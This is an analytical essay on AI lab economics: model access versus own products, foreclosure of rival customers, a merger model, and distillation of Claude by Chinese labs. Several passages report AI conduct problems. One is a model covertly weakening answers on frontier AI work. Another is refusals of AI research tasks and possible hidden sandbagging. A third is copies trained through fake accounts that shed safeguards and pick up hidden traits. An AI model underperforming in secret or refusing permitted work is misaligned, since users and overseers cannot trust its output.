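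Whether a lab earns more by keeping its model depends on whether the model becomes less valuable to one user when others get it. Software that reviews contracts mostly keeps its value, because a law firm can check a lease just as quickly when a competitor has the same software, although competition may force both to charge less. In trading, a model can lose value as more firms use it. Suppose a model finds a pattern in share prices worth $10 million a year to the only firm that knows about it. When a second firm starts trading on the pattern, the price differences shrink, and the two firms together may earn less than $10 million. A lab with that model could make more by trading than by selling access to ten trading firms.

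Drug discovery resembles both cases. The first company to find a useful molecule can patent it, which gives a lab a reason to keep a model that finds them. But turning a molecule into a medicine involves running clinical trials, dealing with regulators and manufacturing the drug, and established drug makers have far more experience of this than any AI lab. A lab might therefore keep the model and sell the molecules it finds to a drug maker, which would be another way of selling a product instead of access.

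Among AI start-ups, the companies that make models have collected most of the revenue so far. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* puts the two labs' share at almost nine-tenths. Some of that revenue comes from other start-ups that pay the labs for access, so the figure doesn't measure the share of the application market held by the labs' own products. Big Technology describes Anthropic's business as mostly API sales in mid-2025 and a strong mix of API sales and its own products a year later.

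### When computing is scarce

The ten-firm example assumes that the lab can serve every customer and still have enough computing capacity for its own products. In 2026 that was often untrue. Google told Meta around March that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026). The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects. Other Google customers had smaller shortfalls.

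Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, which relied on unnamed people, but it fits what Google has said publicly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google Cloud's first-quarter revenue of $20 billion would have been higher with more computing capacity. A shortage is a likelier explanation for the cap on Meta's use of Gemini than Google's rivalry with Meta in advertising and AI, because other customers faced limits too. It is unclear whether Google also reduced the computing available to its own products.

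When computing is scarce, the lab has to compare what each use earns per unit of computing. If the lab with the wide lead has 100 units, it can supply an outside firm that uses 10 units and pays $60 million, or $6 million a unit. One of the lab's own products nets $150 million but uses 30 units, or $5 million a unit. Ten outside firms would use all the computing and bring in $600 million, while three products would use 90 units and net $450 million. The lab should sell to outside firms, even though each of its products earns more than twice what a customer pays. If each product needed only 20 units, it would net $7.5 million a unit, and five products would net $750 million, more than the outside firms would pay.

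A shortage can therefore favour either choice. Flat-price subscriptions make a lab's own products look worse on this measure, because heavy users use more computing without paying more. Products that save customers hours of expensive work look better. A lab could also raise its API prices until demand fell to what it could supply, but long contracts may prevent that, and customers who leave over the higher price may not come back.

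The labs also want computing for research. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. As he reads its stock-market filing, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that view, a lab may get the most value from a strong model by using it for research that brings in no revenue for now. The lab could still sell the model, but customers would get only the computing left over from research.

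Computing shortages can also make a lab's motives hard to judge from outside. Anthropic may have had two real reasons for cutting off Windsurf. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan cited both limited computing and OpenAI's planned takeover of Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

Customers who can't get enough access to one model look for another. The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) reports that Meta used Gemini for content moderation and safety work and began moving some of its work to its own model, Muse Spark. Few companies have their own frontier model, but those that do may never return, so a lab that counts only this year's fees will underestimate what it loses by turning them away.

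### When users gain from a merger of model and product

The most profitable choice for the lab may not be the best one for users. When the lab in the example sells to everyone under the wide lead, the ten firms together keep $400 million of the gain, and competition may lead them to pass some of that on to users through lower prices or better products. If the lab keeps the model and builds six products, users in the other four markets get no benefit from it. In the six markets the lab enters, users may get a better product than before or pay more for a similar one.

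*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyses a simpler case, in which a lab merges with the one firm that builds on its model. In the November 2026 version, the players are the lab, the downstream firm, a rival lab and the users, and the analysis covers two periods.

In the first period, the lab is the only supplier. It sets a high or low fee per unit of use and decides how open to be, meaning how much information, how many tools and what rights to give firms that want to adapt its model. The downstream firm then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. That effort determines how good its product is, and users use a better product more. In the second period, the rival lab arrives with a low fee, and the downstream firm chooses one of the two models to adapt.

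Two things affect whether the firm stays with the first lab or switches to the rival. What the first lab published earlier makes the rival's model easier to adapt, because the firm can reuse public tools and configurations. The firm's experience with the first lab's model makes that model easier to keep using. Xu and colleagues call the strength of this learning *k*. If *Q* is the effort the firm made in the first period and *η* is the lab's openness in that period, the firm stays when *kQ* is at least as large as *η*.

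A merger helps by removing the fee. Suppose the firm earns 5 for each unit of use and pays the lab 2.5 of it. The firm will improve its product only while winning another unit of use costs less than 2.5, although that unit is worth 5 to the two companies together. After a merger, the limit rises to 5. In the equations, effort in the first period is (1 + *η*)(*θ* − *w*)/2*c*, where *θ* is revenue per unit of use, *w* is the fee and *c* sets the cost of adaptation. If *w* falls from 2.5 to zero and openness stays the same, effort doubles. More effort also leads to more use and more learning, which makes the product cheaper to improve in the second period.

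The merger does harm by removing the choice of model. In the main version of the analysis, the merged company uses only its own model, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Whether users gain overall depends on how much the company learns by staying with one model.

The table applies the equations to the values Xu and colleagues use in their comparison of merged and separate companies. The units are arbitrary. Users' benefit is the value they get from the product minus what it costs them to use it, added over both periods.

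| Strength of learning, *k* | Users' benefit, separate companies | Users' benefit, merged company | Joint profit of lab and firm, separate | Profit of merged company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 103.8 | 39.1 | 43.4 | 31.3 |
| 0.15 | 103.8 | 92.8 | 43.4 | 45.9 |
| 0.20 | 29.5 | 118.4 | 26.9 | 50.8 |

Without any learning, the merger is bad for the merging companies and for users, because the downstream firm would have done much better by switching to the rival. When *k* is 0.20, the merger is good for both. The middle row is the worrying case, because the merger is profitable but leaves users worse off. With these values, that happens when *k* is between about 0.12 and 0.17. Total welfare, which also counts the rival lab's lost profit, rises only when *k* is above about 0.18.

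Users do so badly with separate companies in the last row because the lab changes its strategy. When learning is weak, the lab charges the high fee, opens its model fully and accepts that the firm will leave. Once learning is strong enough, the lab earns more by holding back tools and information so that the firm stays. Adapting the model then costs more, and the product gets worse in both periods. A merged company has no reason to hold anything back, because its own product team can't leave.

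The result depends on some strong assumptions. The first is that the lab's early openness helps the firm adapt the rival's model later but doesn't make the lab's own next model easier to adapt, which makes switching more attractive in the second period. Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix. They also assume that the competing models are about equally capable, so the analysis fits a close race between labs better than one in which a single lab is far ahead. Finally, they include only one downstream firm, so the figures leave out the harm a lab would do if it bought one legal software company and stopped supplying the others.

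In another appendix, the merged company can use the rival lab's model for part of its work, which improves welfare compared with a complete ban. But a company with enough experience of its own model may stop using the rival's even when allowed to use it. That switch can reduce welfare, because the company doesn't take into account the losses to users and the rival lab. Evidence that a product uses outside models is therefore worth more than a promise to allow them.

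Governments could respond to these problems by requiring labs to be fully open. Xu and colleagues find that such a rule usually does no harm and often helps, but it can make society worse off when learning is very strong, a result they call the "openness trap". Without the rule, a lab in that case charges a low fee at first to build up a customer that will stay. Full openness makes the rival's model so easy to adopt that the customer will leave anyway, so the lab charges a high fee while it can. The rule makes society worse off if the damage in the first period outweighs the benefit of easier switching in the second.

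With the values used in the table, the trap appears only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range the analysis covers. It can disappear if the firm can carry some of its experience over to another model. A company that writes its tests and instructions to work with several models can carry over more of its experience than one that has tuned everything to Claude.

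## How a supplier can favour its own product over its customers' products

A lab that sells its model to a competitor controls something the competitor needs. It can stop selling, or keep selling but give the competitor slower, less reliable or less capable service than its own product gets. Economists use the term foreclosure for weakening or excluding rivals in either of these ways. Labs openly refused to supply several companies in 2025 and 2026. There is much less evidence that they have quietly given competitors worse service, partly because outsiders would struggle to detect it.

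### What a lab can change

Small differences in service add up when software calls a model many times. If a coding agent makes fifty calls to finish a job and each call takes two seconds longer, the job takes 100 seconds longer. Reliability can matter even more. Lowering the success rate of each call from 99.9% to 99% reduces the share of such jobs that run without a failed call from about 95% to about 60%. The agent can retry, but that takes more time. A programmer comparing two coding tools would notice that one was slower and failed more often, and would probably blame its maker.

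A lab can also cap how many requests a customer sends each minute, limit how much text the model takes in at once, or hold back a feature such as memory between sessions. It can put a new model into its own product weeks before anyone else gets it.

A supplier can charge more for faster service without favouring anyone, as long as everyone gets the same terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. But if Anthropic supplied this mode to Claude Code at cost while a competing tool paid $80, Claude Code would have an advantage that its competitor couldn't match by writing better software.

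Ramzanali and Rajan cite a US Federal Trade Commission investigation, which found that a large cloud company had put the needs of a model maker it had partnered with ahead of a start-up's access to scarce chips. That case involved chips, but a lab that supplies models faces the same choice between a customer and its own business when it is short of computing power.

A lab may also want to favour a company it partly owns. OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, so OpenAI would gain if Harvey beat other legal start-ups that buy the same models. Ramzanali and Rajan point out this incentive but don't show that OpenAI has acted on it. A stake doesn't guarantee good treatment, either. OpenAI cut Cursor off in 2026, even though the same fund had led an $8 million investment in Cursor's maker in October 2023.

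An assistant that chooses which tool or service to use for a request can steer users towards its maker's own products. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, a working paper on foreclosure in AI markets, Besanson (2026) predicts that labs will do this more when their own products are more profitable, when users pay less attention and when outsiders can't easily check. Google already places answers written by Gemini above its ordinary search results. Microsoft, by contrast, let people using Copilot, its office assistant, choose Claude for many tasks in March 2026, although it had invested far more in OpenAI than in Anthropic, which makes Claude. Besanson attributes this to competition and pressure from regulators.

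Finally, a lab can keep its best model for itself or a few partners. Besanson measures this by the gap in ability between the best model and the one on general sale, and by the share of paying customers who can't get the best one. The lab gains nothing from withholding the model if either measure is zero, and gains more as each rises. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, Besanson put the gap in cybersecurity at 25% to 40% and the excluded share at 95%. However, Anthropic restricted the model on security grounds and included competitors such as Google among its partners.

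Besanson argues that this advantage lasts as long as the lab withholds the model. That is true only if no other lab sells an equally good model, and Besanson's analysis includes only one lab.

### When worse service pays

In Besanson's main model, one lab sells several identical competitors access to its AI and also sells its own product. Each potential customer picks one of these products or none, according to quality and price. A product's quality depends partly on the service its maker gets from the lab and partly on the maker's own work. The lab decides how good a service to give itself and its rivals.

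The lab gives rivals worse service than its own product when

α·m·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] > p·ρ·η / q

The table defines these symbols and one more, γ, which determines the size of the difference. The values are for a worked example and don't describe any real company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of a product's quality that comes from the lab's service, as opposed to the product maker's own work | 0.5 |
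| m | The lab's profit margin on each sale of its own product | 1.43 |
| s_U | Share of potential customers who choose the lab's product | 0.3 |
| s | Share who choose each rival product | 0.1 |
| p | Price each rival pays for access to the model | Varies |
| ρ | Probability that a rival buys access and competes | 0.8 |
| η | Percentage rise in ρ when the rivals' service improves by 1% | 0.5 |
| q | Quality of the service rivals get, from 0 to 1 | To be found |
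| γ | How steeply the cost of better service rises | 0.2 |

The lab profits from giving rivals worse service when the customers it wins are worth more than the API income it loses. The left side of the condition is the profit from customers won. The term with (1 − s_U) is the gain from making the lab's own product slightly better, and the term with s is the gain from making one rival's product slightly worse, since some of that rival's customers move to the lab's. The right side is the API income the lab loses because worse service drives rivals away.

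The appendix derives the same condition. The line in the main text that explains the gain from hurting a rival mistakenly has s_U·s_U instead of s_U·s, but the condition has the right term.

The lab improves its own service until a further improvement would cost as much as it brought in. This puts the quality of that service at α·m·s_U·(1 − s_U)/γ = 0.5 × 1.43 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.2 ≈ 0.75. When the lab sets the quality of rivals' service, q, it also counts the API income that better service brings and the sales its own product would lose, so the best q satisfies p·ρ·η/q − α·m·s_U·s = γ·q. At an API price of 0.15, q is about 0.50. The left side of the condition for favouring its own product is then 0.17 and the right side 0.12, so giving rivals worse service pays.

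| API price, p | Quality for the lab's own product | Quality for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

As the API price rises, each rival becomes more valuable as a customer, and the gap closes at a price of about 0.32. Cheap access may therefore have a drawback for the firms that buy it. If competition between labs pushes API prices down, each lab has less to lose by driving away a customer that competes with it.

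Most of the gap in this example arises because the lab earns more by improving its own product than by improving someone else's, not because it is trying to hurt rivals. A supplier with the same costs and no product of its own would give these firms a quality of about 0.55 at a price of 0.15, only slightly better than the 0.50 they get from the lab. So an outsider who measured a large difference in service wouldn't have proof that the lab had set out to harm anyone.

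The calculation holds market shares fixed, although they would change as the products got better or worse. Besanson's model also assumes that each rival pays a flat fee, while labs mostly charge by the token. With token prices, a lab loses income every time a user leaves a rival's product, even if the rival stays in business. Giving rivals worse service would then be profitable less often than the condition implies.

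A larger limitation is that the model has only one supplier. Its only allowance for customers switching to another lab is η, which also covers firms going out of business. Besanson also chose several parameters by judgement, including α, γ and η, because nobody has measured them.

Besanson applies the model to real companies and ranks Google first, with an estimated quality gap of 0.27, ahead of OpenAI at 0.20. But the inputs listed for Google don't produce that result. With α at 0.80, m at 0.40 and γ at 1, Google's own product could have a quality of at most 0.08, while the other listed values would give its rivals more than 0.15. On those numbers, giving rivals worse service wouldn't be profitable. Besanson's estimate that discrimination costs users about $66 billion a year is weaker still, because it multiplies user numbers by an assumed loss per user. The model's condition is useful for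 showing what would tempt a lab to favour its own product, but the company rankings are weak evidence.

A supplier may also have a reason to treat its customers well. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a model provider's profits always rise when the firms that build on its model compete harder on quality. Stronger price competition can reduce the provider's profits, but only when competition on quality is already strong. A lab that earns most of its money from selling access therefore has a reason to want its customers to keep competing on quality. It has more reason to hold a customer back when its own product competes with that customer's.

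### Companies that lost access

The best-documented case is Windsurf, which sold a coding agent that relied heavily on Claude. By April 2025 its sales were running at $100 million a year. That month OpenAI began talks to buy the company for $3 billion, and in early May the press reported a deal. Anthropic then launched Claude 4 without giving Windsurf direct access, while the coding tools Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin seemed to have it from the first day, according to The American Bazaar. In early June Anthropic told Windsurf that it would also lose direct access to older Claude models within five days.

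The two companies described the decision differently. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a DeepLearning.AI news round-up. Anthropic said it was prioritising "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reports that the main reason was OpenAI's expected takeover of Windsurf. A lesser reason was a shortage of computing capacity, which it says Anthropic was working to ease with Amazon's help.

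Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that Anthropic was also motivated by Windsurf's competition with Claude Code. That probably mattered less than the takeover, because Cursor also competed with Claude Code and Anthropic kept supplying it. A shortage of computing capacity can explain why Anthropic wanted to turn a customer away, but OpenAI's interest in Windsurf better explains why Anthropic chose Windsurf.

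OpenAI never completed the purchase. Windsurf had worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. In July Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and other leaders, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. By November Windsurf again offered Claude among more than 20 models, and its default model was based on Claude. Anthropic seems to have dropped its objection once the OpenAI deal fell through.

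In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. According to Brookings, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's models in coding, writing and safety. Anthropic objected that OpenAI was testing GPT-5 this way before its launch. OpenAI replied that its API remained open to Anthropic, according to *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter article credited to ChatGPT. Labs have good reasons to compare their models, above all on safety, but the same tests can show a competitor where its model needs to improve. An outsider can't easily tell which purpose OpenAI's tests mainly served.

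Anthropic's action against xAI in January 2026 went further, because xAI was using Claude through Cursor. Cursor kept its own access. Around the same time, Anthropic cracked down on outside coding tools that used Claude without authorisation, according to a VentureBeat report that Ramzanali and Rajan cite.

Limits on outside tools can affect prices even when the API stays open. If a competing tool can't run on one of Anthropic's flat monthly plans, its users have to buy Claude by the token, which can cost far more. Anthropic can reasonably refuse to let other companies build businesses on a discount meant for its own customers, but refusing also helps make Claude Code the cheapest way to use Claude heavily.

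OpenAI later stopped supplying Cursor after SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, bought the company. This was similar to Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf. Google also limited Meta's use of Gemini, but the more likely cause was a shortage of computing capacity.

In all four disputes, the company that lost access was a rival lab, belonged to one, or was about to be bought by one. None of the disputes involved a lab cutting off an independent firm simply because its application had become too successful. Even so, a start-up has reason to worry, because selling itself to a large lab is one way it might reward its investors. If a takeover offer can lead a supplier to cut off the model a company runs on, the company may be worth less to the buyer and negotiate from a weaker position.

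### What the labs' terms forbid

The labs' contracts give them wide freedom to cut off competitors, and Anthropic's wording, as Brookings quoted it in March 2026, is the broadest.

| Lab | What customers may not do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" |
| Google | Use its services "to develop models that compete with the Services" |
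| OpenAI | Use its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |

The Google and OpenAI terms that Brookings quotes cover only competing models. A law firm's software supplier could build an application on Gemini without breaking Google's rule, even if Google sold a similar application. Anthropic's terms cover competing products of any kind, unless Anthropic has expressly approved them. Brookings reads all three companies' terms as permission to disconnect developers of competing applications, but the passages it quotes support that reading only for Anthropic.

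Anthropic's rule, taken literally, could cover much of its customer base. Cursor and GitHub Copilot compete with Claude Code, and Harvey competes with Claude for Legal. Anthropic has still sold access to many such firms, which suggests that it enforces the rule selectively or has approved these uses. Customers may not know which is true. A small company can build a product that Anthropic has no interest in today and be competing with an Anthropic product a year later.

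The rule is also hard to enforce against the companies it most obviously targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in an interview that the company wasn't perfect at stopping other model makers from using Claude internally. A well-funded lab may be able to get access to Claude through another company, as xAI did, while a start-up whose whole product runs on Claude is easy to find.

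### Worse answers that users can't see

A customer knows at once when a lab cuts off its access to a model. A lab could also weaken the model's answers without telling anyone. Anthropic built this kind of limit into Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from Claude Fable's system card, a document about the model's safety. Anthropic had made the model less effective at work on frontier AI development, such as designing the systems that train a large model across many chips. The user would see no sign that Fable could have given a better answer. *Behold Mythos!*, from DeepLearning.AI, lists the methods Anthropic named, which included rewriting the request, altering the model's internal activity as it worked, and fine-tuning a small number of extra parameters.

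Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Researchers and developers protested within hours. By the next day Anthropic had apologised, said it had made the wrong trade-off, and promised to make the limits visible.

According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when someone using Anthropic's own apps asks for this kind of help, the request now goes to a weaker Opus model and the user sees which model answered. API customers don't get that automatic switch by default, so a downstream firm may have to handle the interruption itself. This is a minor but documented difference between the lab's own apps and its customers' products.

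Anthropic said it set the limits because it was concerned about speeding up other AI developers whose systems would pose similar risks to its own but might have weaker safeguards. It also said using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its top model for frontier research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

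Whatever the motive, a filter that slows down less careful developers also slows down Anthropic's competitors. The case proves that a leading lab has weakened answers for a chosen kind of work and hidden each instance from the person affected, although Anthropic had disclosed the practice in general terms in a 319-page document. It doesn't show that any lab has done this to a legal, medical or coding product that competes with its own.

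Accusations about ordinary service are harder to judge. In early 2026 developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos and other advanced work. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a temporary shortage of computing power, a change in what people were asking or a problem with the tests could all look the same from outside. Developers also complained that year about changes that made Claude Code worse, but Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so those changes are not evidence that Anthropic was favouring it.

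As of April 2026, Besanson had found no public evidence that Claude Code got better treatment than competing tools built on the same API. According to a later article by Hetzscholdt, the independent evaluator METR found in November that the latest Claude models often refused a handful of AI research tasks but showed no meaningful signs of underperforming on purpose. METR acknowledged that its methods could miss deliberate underperformance if it was well hidden. The article also says that Anthropic had openly limited how much Fable 5.2 improved at some of the research most useful for building frontier models. Such a limit still puts a rival lab at a disadvantage, but users who know about it can look for another model.

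Independent tests could settle more of these disputes. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a lab's own product and through its API at the same time of day, then comparing speed, errors and the amount of text the model can handle. The testers would repeat this for months, in different places and with customers on different price plans, so that they didn't mistake a brief shortage for a policy. The results could still be disputed, because a lab's product usually adds its own instructions, search tools and stored results. A difference might come from better software around the model, which is a legitimate advantage. Nobody had published systematic measurements of this kind by April 2026.

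### Whether customers can leave

The labs' best defence against these worries is that customers can switch to another supplier. Brookings argues that a refusal to supply can destroy only a business that has no alternative. In March 2026 it considered the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google equally capable for coding. Later that year, Anthropic offered Cursor more computing capacity within hours of OpenAI's decision, which supports the argument.

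In Besanson's example, customers are better protected when they are more willing to leave, even though there is only one lab. If η doubles from 0.5 to 1, making customers twice as sensitive to poor service, the quality they get at a price of 0.15 rises from 0.50 to about 0.72, which nearly closes the gap with the lab's own product. Secrecy weakens this protection, because customers can't respond to worse service that they haven't noticed.

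Windsurf adapted quickly, but five days is very little time to replace a central part of a product, even when good substitutes exist. It found other companies that could supply the older Claude models, and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts to reach Claude 4. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reports that Windsurf offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount and removed free users' direct access to the affected Claude models. Some frustrated users still left for competitors.

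Alternative suppliers are less useful to a customer if all the labs want to compete in that customer's market. Brookings warns that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each enforce restrictive terms. They wouldn't need to coordinate to do so. But each would also have a reason to supply a customer that another had turned away, unless a rival lab owned that customer.

Customers can switch to open-weight models if a supplier favours its own product, and no American lab can prevent this. Brookings describes GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as similar to American models at coding and much cheaper. It also quotes Martin Casado's estimate of an 80% chance that a start-up seeking money from his firm is using a Chinese open model. That estimate may not apply to business in general, since open-weight models had only a small share of business use in 2025. Some customers won't accept a Chinese model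 even when it runs on American servers. Open models may also be months behind the best model, which matters for work that needs it.

Switching to another lab's model has become harder as models have turned into agents. When a chatbot answered one question at a time, a firm could often replace its model by changing a few lines of code and testing the results. An agent works through a long task and builds up reasoning that later steps depend on. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing tool, explains that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all encrypt this hidden reasoning. A firm can send it back to the lab that produced it, but can't read it or pass it to another lab's model. The firm can give the new model a written summary of the conclusions, but that model then has to reconstruct the rest.

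This hidden reasoning can make a large difference to performance. According to an OpenAI post cited by Mozilla.ai, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's hidden reasoning between steps and automatically condensed long histories. The model also used a sixth as many output tokens. Any developer can use these features, so they don't favour OpenAI's products by themselves. But a firm that relies on them has to rebuild part of its product to switch suppliers, and it may lose much of the improvement until it does.

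Similarly, if a lab stores what an agent has learned about a company's staff and projects, the company may find it hard to export that information or share it with a second model. Labs also train their models to work especially well with their own tools, so a product built around those tools can get worse when it switches to another lab's model.

Besanson describes how a lab could exploit these costs by giving customers excellent service while they are deciding what to build on, then making the service worse once they have committed. Suppose a firm would earn $10 million a year with good service from its present lab and $8 million with another lab, but moving would cost $3 million. Moving would leave the firm with $5 million in the first year, so the present lab could make its service worse until the firm earned just over $5 million, and the firm would still stay. If moving cost $500,000,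 the lab couldn't push the firm's earnings below $7.5 million without losing it.

Firms can keep that cost down by storing their agents' memory themselves, testing several models regularly, and using a gateway to send requests to different suppliers. Besanson accepts that these measures weaken a supplier's temptation to discriminate. But they cost money to maintain, and a firm that uses only the features all labs share may lose some of the performance that made one lab's model attractive.

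The most determined customers train their own models, as Cursor and Harvey have begun to do. Others have bought companies that train models. Xu and colleagues give the example of Databricks, which acquired MosaicML in July 2023 and added MosaicML's tools to its data platform for businesses. A firm's own model can handle routine requests without matching a frontier lab's at everything, and the firm can buy access to a better model for the hardest work. Having its own model also strengthens the firm's position in price negotiations.

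Training its own model saves a company money only if the company has enough work to spread the cost over. Suppose a company spends $40 million a year on a lab's API and could move 70% of that work, worth $28 million, to its own model. If the model costs $15 million a year to develop and a third of the API price to run, the company spends about $24.3 million on that work and saves $3.7 million. A company with a $10 million API bill could move $7 million of work, but developing and running the model would cost it about $17.3 million. Unless independence is worth more than $10 million a year to the smaller company, it has to rely on other suppliers competing for its business to protect it.

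## Copying a model through its answers

A company can save much of the work of building a model by sending a stronger model many questions and training its own to give similar answers. This technique is called distillation, and researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the other the student. Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A competitor that distils a lab's model without permission can gain an ability for a fraction of the time and money the lab spent on it, which gives the lab a reason to limit who can use its best model.

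### What a student learns from its teacher

In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the next word is "bank" and a 20% chance that it is "lender". A competitor using an API usually sees only the words the teacher outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data, or text that a model has written.

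Competitors particularly want the teacher's reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. The reasoning shows the student how the teacher found a solution and which approaches it rejected, whereas a finished program shows only the solution. A strong model can also write practice tasks, or mark the student's attempts so the student learns by trial and error.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, measured the gain from this kind of copying in January 2025, using its own R1 model as the teacher. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, and the student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. R1 itself solved 79.8%. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without a teacher, the model solved only 47.0%. A competitor copying another lab's model would find this harder, because DeepSeek owned the teacher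 and could read all of its reasoning.

Anthropic has run tests with Claude as the teacher. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement in coding, cyberattacks or biology. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), calls the improvement significant but gives no scores. It adds that the student can also improve in subjects that the copied exchanges barely mention, because it picks up general reasoning ability.

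It is much less clear how much of Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the accusations don't measure its role in China's AI industry as a whole. Some evidence comes from ByteDance, whose founder barred researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026).

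### What the labs say happened

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April.

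The September report named seven labs, all based in China, and gave these figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
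| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The other two labs were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's Claude sessions. MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect its users' sessions. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

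These are counts of traffic, which isn't the same as training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Those customers unknowingly sent an American company confidential material, including working passwords for a Russian government database.

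A single account in such a campaign may look ordinary. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A programmer whose agent makes fifty calls per job would reach that number with seventeen jobs a day. Anthropic therefore looks for groups of accounts that share payment methods, timing or repeated prompts.

Anthropic says it identified the labs through internet addresses, request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and evidence from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also competes with the labs it named and uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. But others have made similar accusations. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that the US National Security Agency and other agencies accused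 six Chinese companies on 8 September, and that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation three weeks later.

In June, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper by the time of publication. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was common across the industry. He is right that it is common, but that doesn't answer the accusation about fake accounts.

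### Abilities without the safeguards

Much of the protection against misuse of Claude comes from filters, monitoring and account checks that run on the lab's or its partners' servers. A student model trained on Claude's text doesn't acquire these safeguards. It may learn to refuse some requests, but whoever trains it can leave the refusals out of the training data.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) warns, in a passage that 龙 translates, that a copy with the original model's dangerous abilities but too few protections could cause harm even if the original has strict ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the same concern in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

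A lab can't prevent dangerous copies just by making its model refuse to discuss dangerous subjects. Anthropic found that a distilled model could help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyberattacks even when the exchanges it learned from contained little about either. The copy may also pick up unwanted behaviour. Penligent, a software vendor, notes experiments in which models picked up hidden traits from numbers or code that another model had written, and says the risk depends heavily on how the two models are related.

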